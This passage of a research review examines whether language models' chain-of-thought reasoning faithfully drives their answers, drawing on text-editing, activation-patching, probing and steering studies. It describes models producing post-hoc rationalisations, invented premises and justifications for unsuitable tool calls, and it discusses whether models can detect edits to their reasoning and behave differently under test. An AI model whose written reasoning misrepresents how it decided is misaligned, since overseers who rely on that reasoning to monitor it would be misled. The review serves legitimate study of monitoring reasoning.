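Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the experiment on model size with other model families. At first they found the same pattern, in which medium-sized models changed their answers most often and small and large models changed them less.

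Bentham and colleagues suspected that the small models had a different reason for sticking to their answers, which was that some models favour a particular position in the list of options. A model that always picks D will do so with or without reasoning, so it will appear to ignore what it wrote when it simply can't do the task. As they explain in their slides, they estimated this effect by shuffling the options and checking how often a model gave the same answer without any reasoning. They then compared how often a model's answers with and without reasoning matched with how often they would match from this habit alone.

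After the correction, the small models no longer looked unfaithful, and medium-sized models lost their apparent advantage. In a linear fit, accuracy accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the corrected score (R² = 0.74). Bentham and colleagues doubt that such a score measures faithfulness at all.

A model that can do a task without written steps has less need of them, so reliance should fall as accuracy rises. The result therefore does little to discredit the score as a measure of reliance. It is much more damaging to comparisons of honesty between models, because ranking models by how rarely they change their answers largely ranks them by ability. Someone who picks a weaker model on these grounds gets one that depends more on its text, but that text may not be more accurate. Bentham and colleagues ask whether large models really write less faithful reasoning, or whether existing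 methods can't find the evidence that it is faithful.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared automatic measures of a model's behaviour with the human labels in FaithCoT-Bench. Flagging every wrong answer as unfaithful gave an AUC of 0.696, which matched or beat all of these measures. Among correct answers, the measures reached AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67. Among wrong answers, which accounted for 69% of the chains labelled unfaithful, none was detectably better than chance. A language model that read and judged the reasoning did best, with an AUC of 0.782.

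That last figure only shows that the judge often agreed with the human labels, so Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings of faithfulness applies to it too.

### Altering the text changes how the model uses it

All of these tests except simple truncation put words into the reasoning that the model didn't write, and even truncation stops the text in an unnatural place. If the model treats such text differently from its own unedited reasoning, the results may be weak evidence of how it ordinarily behaves.

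Kang and colleagues found direct evidence that a model often doesn't use the intermediate results it writes. To add 111 and 435, for example, their model writes that 111 + 400 = 511, then that 511 + 30 = 541, and finally that 541 + 5 = 546. The researchers changed the second 511 to 611, so a model using that number would write 641 next. Across all the sums, the model wrote the result that followed from the altered number at this step only 21.1% of the time.

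That result depends on which numbers the researchers changed, so it does not by itself show that the model mostly ignored its written steps. The text contains the number 511 twice, as the result of one step and at the start of the next. When the researchers changed only the first copy, the model followed the change 9.4% of the time. When they changed both copies, it followed the change every time. The final answer showed the same pattern. Changing only the last statement of the sum had no effect, but when the previous statement agreed with the change, the model followed it in 99.2% of cases.

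Kang and colleagues then examined attention, the mechanism by which the model draws information from earlier tokens. They recorded how much the model drew from each position while reading unaltered sums, then forced it to use the same pattern while reading an altered one. It now followed the altered number 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when its attention was free. As a control, they forced it to use patterns recorded on other altered sums, and it followed the altered number only 14.7% of the time, so forcing a fixed pattern does not in itself make the model follow the text. Apparently the error itself causes the model to draw information from different positions.

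Another experiment changed the model's activations at one layer at a time instead of changing the text. The model mostly produced the altered result when the change was made at a middle layer, between layers 5 and 19, but kept to the original result when the change was made earlier. This fits the idea that the early layers detect that something is wrong and miss changes made after them.

These results come from one fairly small model and one type of problem, and the researchers concentrated on the step where the effect was especially clear. Forcing an attention pattern on the network is also an intervention, so neither 73.3% nor 21.1% is the model's true reliance on the unaltered text. The experiment still undermines one of the paper's own conclusions. In another test, the researchers changed the result of the last addition, found that the model copied the altered sum only about half the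 time, and concluded that it had settled on the original answer independently of its reasoning. But the altered text still contained "541 + 5", so the model could have recalculated the correct sum.

If models can tell that someone has edited their reasoning, they might deliberately behave differently during a test. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether four large open models (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B) could detect such edits. They altered half of the chains of thought, for instance by inserting an irrelevant step, deleting the second half, paraphrasing the text or substituting another model's reasoning, and asked each model to judge whether its reasoning had been changed.

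Without a warning that their reasoning might have been changed, the models did no better than chance at detecting changes. With a warning, they usually did only slightly better, and on two of the three sets of questions most of them couldn't reliably tell that half of their reasoning was missing. They were about as good at detecting changes in other models' reasoning as in their own. In a further test, the researchers told the models what kind of change had been made and asked them to locate it. The models almost never found a deleted or paraphrased step, but they found an irrelevant inserted step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time.

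This seems to conflict with the arithmetic study, where the model usually pointed out the error, but the difference probably lies in the edits. Kang and colleagues introduced false sums, which a model can catch by checking the arithmetic, while most of the edits in the later study left nothing false in the text. A model can also correct a wrong sum without recognising that someone else introduced the error. And a network may shift its attention away from an out-of-place number even if the model couldn't report doing so.

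The findings of Napa and colleagues make it less likely that the tested models recognise tests that edit their reasoning and strategically adjust their behaviour, but the edit still changes the process under study. The findings also don't cover the leading closed models, because the companies that run them don't let outsiders insert text into the reasoning.

### Why high reliance is not enough

If none of these problems arises and a model's answer changes whenever its reasoning changes, then the reasoning helped determine the answer. But the reasoning may still give a false account of why the model reached that answer.

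This happened in the leftover rice example, where the reasoning left out the remark about the nurse, and Zaman and Srivastava found real cases like it. The text might also affect the answer through something other than its plain meaning, such as a code that human readers can't see. The paraphrase test makes that unlikely for the assistant from 2023, but a model trained under different pressures would need its own test.

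Answers that rely heavily on the reasoning don't always agree with it, either. Wan and colleagues found that models mostly kept the same answer with and without reasoning when their prior belief was strong, but more often gave an answer that their own text didn't support when that belief was weak. A researcher who used low reliance as a sign of unfaithful reasoning would therefore pick out the questions where these mismatches were less common.

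Evidence that a model settled on its answer early can be misleading, because the model may also state its conclusion early, which lets the reader see that the remaining text came after the decision. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared two measures across 56 combinations of model and question set: how often a model strongly favoured its final answer by the middle of its reasoning, much as in early answering, and how closely the point where the model settled on its answer matched the point where the text reached it. The correlation between them was only 0.048.

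## Replacing a single reasoning step

A step in a chain of thought is load-bearing if the model uses its content to reach the answer. To find these steps, researchers change one step at a time and let the model continue from there, because scores for the whole chain don't show which steps matter.

### A chain of invented facts

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B, lists of facts about made-up names. The models couldn't know these facts from training, so they had to look them up in the list. Each question took between two and six lookups, or hops. A three-hop question might come with these facts, mixed in with irrelevant ones:

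- The mentor of Dravil is Tosken.
- The rival of Tosken is Grunep.
- The tutor of Grunep is Malvik.
- The tutor of Pelmor is Sarnid.

The question is who tutored the rival of Dravil's mentor. The model must write the result of each lookup as a numbered step, so it writes Tosken, Grunep and Malvik, then answers Malvik.

To test the second step, the researchers make another version of the list in which Tosken's rival is Pelmor. With this list, the model writes Tosken, Pelmor and Sarnid. The researchers record its activations in one layer of the residual stream at the tokens of "Pelmor". They then replay the model's original text, with the original list, up to the end of the second step. At the tokens of "Grunep", they overwrite that layer's activations with the recorded ones and let the model continue.

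The list and the written steps still give Grunep as the rival. If the model uses its second step, it should look up Pelmor's tutor and answer Sarnid; otherwise, it should answer Malvik as before. The researchers know both possible outcomes before they run the test. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) applies the same logic to networks in general, working out what a swap should do if a proposed account of the computation is right, then checking whether the network does it.

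A switch to the predicted answer is stronger evidence that the model was using the step than a switch to some other answer. Overwriting activations can damage the computation and cause a wrong answer even if the model wasn't using the step, but damage alone would seldom produce Sarnid in particular. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane therefore counted an answer as depending on a step only if it switched to the predicted name.

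Even a switch to "Sarnid" has another possible explanation. When the researchers recorded the activations at "Pelmor", the model had the whole list in its context and may already have computed the final answer. The patch might then have carried over "Sarnid" as well as "Pelmor". Editing the text avoids this problem because it inserts only the name. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also ran this test, replacing "Grunep" with "Pelmor" in the written step, deleting everything after it, and letting the model continue.

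The table shows how often Qwen3-4B switched to the predicted answer. The patches are at layer 8 of 36.

| What the researchers changed | Switched to the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Activations at the stated step | 76.9% |
| Activations at a random position | 11.3% |
| Activations at the underlying fact in the list | 83% |
| The name in the written step | 88.2% |

The model's answer therefore depended on most of the stated steps. As expected, patching after the model had given its answer never changed it. Patching at layer 4 worked about as well as at layer 8 (78.3%), but it is closer to swapping the word itself, so the researchers based their main result on layer 8. By layer 20 the effect had disappeared, presumably because the model had already used the relevant information from the earlier layers.

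### Why editing the text gives a higher score

On the same items, the share of steps found to be load-bearing was 11.4 percentage points higher with text editing than with patching. In 111 cases the answer switched only under the text edit, and in 14 only under the patch. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much a model uses its steps. They suggest that after an edit, the model may simply be re-reading a transcript that is no longer consistent.

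That doesn't seem like a good reason to discount the result. A model that reads "Pelmor" and looks up Pelmor's tutor is using the step, and it can read its own unedited text the same way.

It is at least as likely that patching misses steps the model does use. A text edit removes "Grunep" from the written steps, so every layer processes "Pelmor" instead. A patch at layer 8 leaves "Grunep" in the layers below, and the model can still use those layers when it writes the next step. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe this problem using an OR gate, a circuit that is on if either of its two inputs is on. If the network can get the same information by two routes, corrupting only one has no effect, and that route looks unimportant when it isn't. The patches also covered only part of a name when the two names had different numbers of tokens.

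The result for the underlying fact suggests how much patching misses. The model can learn who Tosken's rival is only from the list, so its correct answers should nearly always depend on that fact. Yet patching the fact changed only 83% of answers as predicted. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane treat this figure as the most that patching could achieve and say the stated steps reach about 96% of it (76.9 divided by 83 is closer to 93%). But text editing exceeded 83%, so that figure is a limit of the patching method, not of how much the model depends on its steps.

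Text edits can also mislead by making a step look more important than it is. An edited name may lead the model to do a lookup when it would otherwise have relied on an answer it had worked out internally. Edits can also make a step look less important than it is. In the sums that Kang and colleagues studied, a false number caused the model to get its information from elsewhere. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane advise treating text-editing scores as upper bounds, but this example shows that they aren't always upper bounds.

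### Corrupting a step in easy and hard tasks

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* uses text edits on more familiar tasks. Its main experiments are on Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. The researchers took questions the model had answered correctly, corrupted one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and let the model continue.

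Suppose the model has written that someone with 5 apples buys 3 more and now has 8. The researchers change this to 7 more apples and a total of 12. The model may ignore the change and continue with 8, or point out that the question says 3. It may also continue with 12 and get the wrong answer, which the researchers call error propagation. Whether a model ignored an error or corrected it is often a matter of opinion. Among continuations with a correct final answer, the share judged to have ignored the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions given to the judging model. The rate of error propagation is much more reliable, and two human annotators agreed on whether the error had propagated in all 500 cases they checked.

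The researchers compared easy and hard arithmetic, using two types of edit. One changed the numbers or operations in a step, and the other inserted a false claim in words, such as a confident statement of the wrong answer. The table shows how often the error propagated.

| Type of edit | School word problems (easy) | Multi-step arithmetic (hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Verbal | 6.5% | 18.6% |

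With numerical edits, the rate was 16 times as high on the hard task. But this comparison exaggerates the effect of difficulty, because most of the edits behind the 3.9% swapped an operation, such as plus for minus, while those behind the 64.5% changed a number. When the researchers changed numbers by the same amount in both tasks, error propagation was 7.5 to 11 times as high on the hard task. The size of the change hardly mattered on the hard task, where adding 1 to a number did about as much harm as doubling it and adding 3.

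The researchers also estimated how much task difficulty and the type of edit each contributed to error propagation. They ranked the tasks in four levels of difficulty and fitted a statistical model to 28,584 continuations. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of what the model could explain, the type of edit for 0.8%, and the interaction between the two for 0.4%. When they entered difficulty into the model first, the shares were 96.7%, 2.9% and 0.4%.

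This makes the type of edit look less important than it is. The calculation included only numerical edits for multi-step arithmetic, the hardest of the four levels, so it couldn't be used to compare the two types there. The table allows that comparison and shows a gap of 46 percentage points. On two other tasks, evaluating true-or-false expressions and counting objects, numerical edits caused slightly fewer errors than verbal ones. The type of edit evidently matters when the edit corrupts the calculation that the task requires.

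The results on MMLU are better evidence for the effect of difficulty, because all the questions have four options and the researchers used the same five verbal edits throughout. Error propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology, where Gemma got 93% of the original questions right, to 53.7% in global facts. It was generally higher in subjects where Gemma was less accurate. In college mathematics, for example, Gemma got 36% of the original questions right, and error propagation was 52.2%.

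In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, error propagation also rose from about 12% on arithmetic word problems to about 78% on multi-step arithmetic. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs was much less prone to follow a corrupted step, with rates of 5.1% on the word problems, 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks that includes the multi-step arithmetic.

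### Why difficulty seems to have opposite effects

In the experiments with invented facts, more hops didn't make the models depend more on each step. The rate for Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79% at every number of hops, and the rate for Qwen3-1.7B fell from 68.4% with two hops to 29.7% with six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane take this drop as a sign that the smaller model's steps become mere narration as the task gets harder. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that models depend on their reasoning for hard tasks but not for easy ones.

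Part of the conflict comes from differences in what makes the tasks hard. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane added more lookups, each about as easy as the last. The other researchers compared tasks that differ in whether the model can manage without its written steps. If someone changes the number of apples, Gemma can easily add 5 and 3 again, but redoing a long calculation is harder.

A model can also use some written steps in a calculation and ignore others. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained a small model to multiply four-digit numbers in written steps, then changed one intermediate number and checked whether the result changed accordingly. When they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4 in 8493 × 7, the model wrote 59471 instead of 59451, as expected. But when the multiplier was 0 or 1, the model often ignored the altered digit, apparently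 because it could copy the result directly. These shortcuts were the most common reason the result didn't change as expected.

The two studies also count different outcomes. Suppose a model always uses its written steps but gets each later lookup right 80% of the time. If researchers replace the first of six steps, the model must do five more lookups and reaches the predicted answer 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane would call 33% of these steps load-bearing. Researchers who count every wrong answer as error propagation would report a rate of nearly 100%. As tasks get harder and the model makes more mistakes, the first score falls and the second rises, even if the model uses its steps just as much.

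This may explain much of the smaller model's decline. It was evidently prone to mistakes, since it answered only 120 of the 250 original questions correctly and in the required format, compared with 224 for Qwen3-4B. Its text-editing score was between 9 and 19 points above its patching score at every number of hops, so the text-editing score must have fallen too, from at least 77% with two hops to at most 49% with six.

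The share of final steps, where the model only has to copy a name into its answer afterwards, also falls as the number of hops increases. It is half in a two-hop question and one in six in a six-hop question.

The smaller model may still have ignored more of its steps on longer questions. To find out, one would have to sort its failures on six-hop questions into those where it kept its original answer and those where it gave another name. Only the first kind suggests that its answer didn't depend on the step.

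*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* has the opposite weakness. A wrong answer after an edit may mean that the model used the false step, or only that the edit confused it, and confusion is probably more common on hard tasks. The researchers checked whether words and numbers found only in the corrupted step reappeared in the continuation. They reappeared more often when the model went wrong than when it ignored the error, but on BIG-Bench Hard the shares were only 1.7% and 0.8%. Predicting the wrong answer that each numerical edit should produce, as Zhu and colleagues did, would have been a better test.

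The two sets of results are therefore compatible. A model seems to depend on a written step when it cannot easily get the same information elsewhere, but how often this leads to a particular answer also depends on how well the model handles the remaining steps.

### Larger models and longer chains

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane tested only two models, both from the Qwen3 family, on an artificial lookup task with one name per step. They note that mathematics and programming may give different results. The models in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Both studies left out questions the model had originally got wrong, where a false step would matter most to someone checking the reasoning.

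There is little evidence on the effect of model size. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked for internal features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. When they removed these features, the probability of the answer generally fell further in larger models of the same family. This is consistent with the difference between the two Qwen3 models, but the experiment tested features shared by direct and reasoned answers, not whether the model uses any particular reasoning step.

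Larger reasoning models are also better at recovering from a bad step. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open models with up to 32 billion parameters on tasks that included competition mathematics. They inserted false steps, invented facts or random characters into the reasoning, and the models usually still reached the right answer, often after writing something like "wait" or "let me check". Changes made earlier in the reasoning did more harm, as they did in Gemma. But they used only problems that all nine models could solve, which were probably easy for the larger ones.

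In a long chain of thought, a step can also look unimportant because other steps repeat its content. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, deleted or replaced single steps in the mathematical reasoning of five models, whose chains averaged between about 70 and 190 steps. They left all the later steps in place, and the change rarely made a meaningful difference to the answer. They attribute this to redundancy. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* reports that corrupting a randomly chosen step lowered accuracy by only about 2 percentage points.

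Nikankin and colleagues therefore removed many steps together. They kept only problems that the models could rarely solve without reasoning, and cut each chain at the point where the model could first give the right answer. They also removed any step that gave away the answer on its own. Then they deleted steps one after another for as long as the model still answered correctly. On average, 18% to 31% of the steps were enough. The model needed these steps as a group, though it could usually do without any one of them in the full chain.

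These steps are hard to identify from the text. When Nikankin and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to pick them out, it was right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes trained on the models' own activations were right about 80% of the time or more, using only the step and what came before it. Unlike Gemini, the probes were trained on labelled examples, but they also did better than a text classifier trained on the same labels.

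## Predicting the answer before any reasoning is written

Removing or editing steps shows how a model uses reasoning it has already written. Researchers can also train a probe to predict the final answer from the model's activations after it has read the question but before it has written anything. Mirtaheri and Belkin's early probes similarly predicted whether a hint would change an answer, but the same approach works on ordinary questions without hints.

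### A probe made from two averages

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (also titled *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*), tested five small non-reasoning models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. They used four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as a man at the battle of Iwo Jima speaking into his iPhone; whether a conclusion follows from some premises; whether an action is socially acceptable; and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each prompt contained four solved examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:".

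The researchers recorded the residual stream at that final colon, the last token before the model's own reasoning. They sorted the activations from 500 training questions by the answer the model went on to give, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The result, w, is the direction that leads from a typical "no" to a typical "yes". For a new question with activations x, the probe's score is the cosine of the angle between x and w:

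score = (x · w) / (|x| × |w|)

Real activations are long lists of numbers, but this example uses only two. If the averages are (3, 1) for "yes" and (1, 2) for "no", then w is (2, −1). A question with activations (4, 1) scores 0.76 and one with (1, 3) scores −0.14, so the probe ranks the first as more likely to end in "yes". The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen question that ended in "yes" scores higher than a randomly chosen one that ended in "no".

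The table gives the range of results across the five models, except for accuracy, which is averaged. The last two columns come from tests on 50 correct responses per model and task. In one, the researchers replaced the reasoning with three dots. In the other, GPT-5 edited the reasoning slightly so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it.

| Task | Probe AUC | Accuracy gained from reasoning | Answers changed by removing it | Answers changed by making it wrong |
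|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 1.2 points | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | −0.2 points | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 9.4 points | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 9.7 points | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Cox and colleagues expected the lower scores on logical deduction, because written reasoning improves accuracy most on that task. If a model works out the answer as it writes, activations recorded beforehand can't contain it.

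Their figures complicate this explanation. Reasoning helped nearly as much on sports, where the probes did much better. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (24 points) and had the highest AUC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest. Gemma 2 2B got only 62% of these questions right, so many of its answers may have been little better than guesses, which no probe could predict.

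The results of the two tests of the reasoning differ most on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that the models form an answer before reasoning but can still change it.

How much the written reasoning contributes is also unclear. Qwen 2.5 7B got 87.0% of the anachronism questions right with reasoning and 75.2% without it, yet removing the reasoning changed only 6% of its correct answers. To measure accuracy without reasoning, the researchers also stripped the reasoning from the solved examples in the prompt, but they left it in for the removal test. Part of the apparent benefit may therefore come from the reasoning in those examples rather than the model's own.

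### Pushing the model towards the other answer

To find out whether the direction w has any effect on the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the activations while the model was writing:

x′ = x + αw

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative α towards "no". On questions the model had answered correctly, the researchers pushed it towards the wrong answer, with strengths from 2 to 20. As a control, they pushed it by the same amount in random directions at right angles to w.

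Steering along w changed more answers than the random pushes did in every model and on every task. In their workshop abstract, Cox and colleagues report that steering changed the answer in more than 50% of cases. The effect of the random pushes levelled off at around 50%, since a model too disrupted to reason will guess, and a guess between two options is wrong half the time. The gap between steering and the random pushes is therefore better evidence than the 50% figure alone. It was widest in the two largest models, mainly because random pushes had little effect on them. The researchers also shuffled which option was A and which was B, so steering can't have worked simply by favouring a letter.

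The experiment is less informative about when the model settles on its answer. The researchers found the direction using activations from just before the reasoning, but they applied it to every token the model wrote afterwards, including the final answer. They acknowledge that part of the effect may come from directly biasing the choice of answer tokens. They also never changed the activations at the final colon, which the probe had used to predict the answer. The results therefore show that the direction can change the answer, but not that the state before the reasoning normally determines it.

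### False premises and conclusions that don't follow

Cox and colleagues also examined what the models wrote when steering changed their answers. Suppose a model is asked whether "Lionel Messi shot a free throw" is a plausible sentence. The correct answer is "no", because Messi is a footballer and free throws belong to basketball. A model steered towards "yes" might write that Messi is a basketball player. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, because the model invents a false premise that supports the new answer. It might instead state both facts correctly and still answer "yes", which they call non-entailment because the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

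Both patterns appear in an earlier forum post by Cox and colleagues on Gemma 2 9B. When asked whether the basketball player De'Aaron Fox could have scored a bicycle kick, the steered model claimed that bicycle kicks are common in basketball. In another response, it correctly wrote that Wayne Rooney plays soccer and that touchdowns belong to American football, then judged it plausible that Rooney had thrown a touchdown in the Super Bowl. The researchers counted 34 cases of non-entailment and 31 of confabulation among 69 steered responses about sport.

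In the later and larger experiment, steering produced incoherent reasoning more often than either confabulation or non-entailment, at least in a random sample of 200 responses. The judge model, GPT-5-mini, first labelled 47 of these as confabulation, in which false premises support the answer, and 40 as non-entailment, in which the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. The largest group, with 108, had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them. One published example from this group breaks down into invented words such as "choyevness". When GPT-5-mini sorted the sample again to check its consistency, it gave the same label in 81.5% of cases.

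In confabulation, the early answer seems to influence the final one through the written reasoning, while in non-entailment it seems to bypass that reasoning. But we would also expect non-entailment if the push acted mainly on the answer tokens and left the reasoning alone, so it can't show that the model had decided beforehand.

The researchers also consider an alternative to confabulation, which is that steering might corrupt what the model recalls, so that it treats Messi as a basketball player and then reasons correctly from that error. They argue that corruption could easily turn a "yes" into a "no", since denying almost any fact is enough, but that turning a "no" into a "yes" is harder because the athlete and the action have to match. The steered model matched them using many different sports. They conclude that the model most likely plans its reasoning to support a predetermined answer.

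The examples can be explained without assuming that the model planned the whole argument. In all three of the confabulated responses shown, the first premise is true and only the second is false. For example, the model correctly calls De'Aaron Fox a basketball player, then assigns the bicycle kick to basketball. Because the push acts on every token, a general tendency to treat things as fitting together could produce the false second premise when the model reaches it.

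Cox and colleagues think a model is more likely to have a general concept, such as "implausible" or "anachronistic", that becomes active for a particular sentence than a dedicated feature for the implausibility of Messi's free throw, which they consider unlikely. They don't claim that the direction stands for "my answer is yes". To check what it represents, they looked at which words it would favour if the network converted it straight into output. For anachronisms, the words included "impossible", but the lists for Gemma 2 2B consist largely of unrelated fragments such as "amsmath", the name of a typesetting package.

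*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* (2026) extends the approach beyond yes-or-no questions. The researchers found a "correctness direction" in models from three families, at the last few tokens of each answer option and the delimiter that follows. The model therefore represents how likely each option is to be right as it processes the list. When the researchers steered along this direction, the models made up reasoning to support whichever option the researchers had chosen. They also found that post-hoc reasoning was less common on questions that require step-by-step mathematics, where a model is less likely to have a good answer by the time it has processed the options.

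Like the experiments of Cox and colleagues, this shows what models write after someone has pushed them towards an answer, but not how often their own early leanings lead to the same kind of text.

### Deciding whether to use a tool

Cox and colleagues repeated their experiments on one reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, and got much weaker results. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even on that task, steering changed barely more answers than random pushes did. They suspect that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the text.

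In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found clearer signs of early decisions in two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They studied the models' decisions about whether to call a tool, an outside program such as a weather service. Each request in their two test collections, When2Call and BFCL, came with a description of the available tools. Some requests suited one of the tools, while for others the correct response was to answer directly, ask for missing details or decline.

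Just before the first token of reasoning, probes could predict whether the model would call a tool. Their AUC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and collection, and above 0.95 in three. The probes became much less accurate about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then recovered and were nearly perfect by the end. The researchers suggest that the early reasoning introduces uncertainty as the model checks its decision. The opening words may also mostly restate the request, so the activations at those tokens carry less information about a decision that the model can still retrieve from the prompt.

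Predictions made before the reasoning agreed with those made at its end more than 80% of the time. Esakkiraja and colleagues take this as evidence that the reasoning may be partly for show. The two predictions could still have differed in up to a fifth of cases. Since the late predictions almost always matched what the model did, the early ones must have been wrong in most of the cases where they differed. Either the early probe misread the activations or the reasoning changed the decision, and the agreement rate alone can't show which.

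The researchers then steered the models towards or away from calling a tool. The table shows how often the decision changed at the strongest setting, out of 100 requests in each case.

| Model | Requests | Pushed away from a call | Pushed towards a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning on | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | When2Call | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning on | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
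| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | BFCL | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, reasoning on | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, reasoning on | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%. As a control, the researchers steered with a direction of similar strength from an unrelated true-or-false task, and no decisions changed. This is a stricter control than a random direction because the network uses the substituted direction for something. Unlike Cox and colleagues, the researchers steered while the model read the prompt, so they changed the state that exists before the reasoning. But they also steered while it wrote, so they didn't isolate the effect of that early state.

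Esakkiraja and colleagues left GPT-OSS-20B out of the steering experiments because it has a mixture-of-experts architecture, which they say needs a different steering technique. The earlier study's failure to steer that model may therefore be due more to the method than to any difference in how reasoning models decide.

Steering Qwen3-4B worked better with reasoning switched on than off in every comparison, and more than twice as well on When2Call. This fits poorly with the idea that the model settled its decision before reasoning and the text merely justified it, because steering should then have worked about as well without the text. The reasoning apparently carries or amplifies much of the effect, though the steering direction may also suit one mode better than the other.

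Steering may mainly have changed decisions that were already close. For each model, collection and direction of steering, the researchers compared the requests where steering changed the decision with those where it didn't. In all eight comparisons, the unsteered reasoning was longer on average for the requests where the decision changed, although in one the difference was tiny. When the researchers steered Qwen3-4B towards calling a tool on When2Call, for example, the unsteered reasoning averaged 420 tokens for those requests and 158 for the others. Longer reasoning often means that a model finds the choice harder.

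### Justifying a call that makes no sense

One user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark", but the model's only tool set the volume. Before the model wrote any reasoning, the probe's estimated probability of a tool call was 0.16. Without steering, the model wrote that it had no way to play music and offered to adjust the volume instead. When the researchers steered it towards a call, it still wrote that the tool only changed the volume. It then reasoned that the user might want the song, that the tool was the volume control, and that the correct action was to set the volume to 100.

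In one example of steering in the other direction, a user asked for a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton, and a suitable search tool was available. The unsteered model called the tool after five sentences. The steered model wrote nearly three times as much, including about whether the city name needed a state after it, and then told the user that the request was incomplete.

Two judge models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted the steered responses into six categories. They agreed on the category for 161 responses where steering had added a tool call. Of these, 156 contained either invented facts, values or intentions, or an obstacle that was acknowledged and then dismissed on weak grounds. The judges also agreed on 88 responses where steering had removed a call, and only 4 of those fell into these two categories. Most of the rest showed lengthy hesitation, a change of direction partway or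 a smooth argument for not calling the tool.

Esakkiraja and colleagues interpret the invented support as rationalisation, and the "Baby Shark" example reads like it. But the difference between adding and removing calls may come largely from the actions themselves. A model that calls an unsuitable tool has to fill in values the user never gave, while a model that declines to call a tool doesn't have to make up anything. One of the categories explicitly includes made-up default values. The judges also knew which response was steered and in which direction, and this may have made them quicker to see a justification as strained.

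### When unnecessary calls become predictable

In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, Ke, Yin and colleagues (August 2026) reached a different conclusion about one error, calling a tool when no available tool suits the request. They tested whether a probe could predict this error. With reasoning switched on, they compared a probe applied at the end of the prompt with one applied just before the end of the reasoning, in four sizes of Qwen3.

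Because these errors are rare, they used average precision as well as AUC. Average precision measures how many of the cases a probe ranks highly are real errors. A perfect probe scores 1, while a random one scores roughly the share of errors in the data.

| Qwen3 size | AUC before reasoning | AUC at the end | Average precision before | Average precision at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.975 | 1.00 | 0.907 | 1.00 |
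| 4B | 0.609 | 0.789 | 0.083 | 0.676 |
| 8B | 0.927 | 0.743 | 0.415 | 0.674 |
| 14B | 0.987 | 1.00 | 0.667 | 1.00 |

On Qwen3-4B, the early probe was barely useful and the late one was much better. Ke and colleagues conclude that "the decision is formed during reasoning". In the same model, Esakkiraja and colleagues could predict tool calls with high accuracy before the first token of reasoning.

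The studies tested their probes on different tasks. Esakkiraja and colleagues mixed requests that suited a tool with requests that didn't, so a probe could do well just by detecting whether a suitable tool was available. Ke and colleagues' probe had to predict which unsuitable requests would cause the model to make a mistake. A sensible decision may be predictable from the prompt even when a mistake isn't.

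The contrast is weaker in the other three model sizes than in Qwen3-4B. Their AUC before reasoning was already between 0.93 and 0.99, so the early activations contained a good deal of information about the coming error. On the 8B model, the late probe had a lower AUC than the early one, though a higher average precision. Calls that the model should have made but didn't were also mostly predictable early, with AUCs of about 0.95 to 0.98 in all four sizes.

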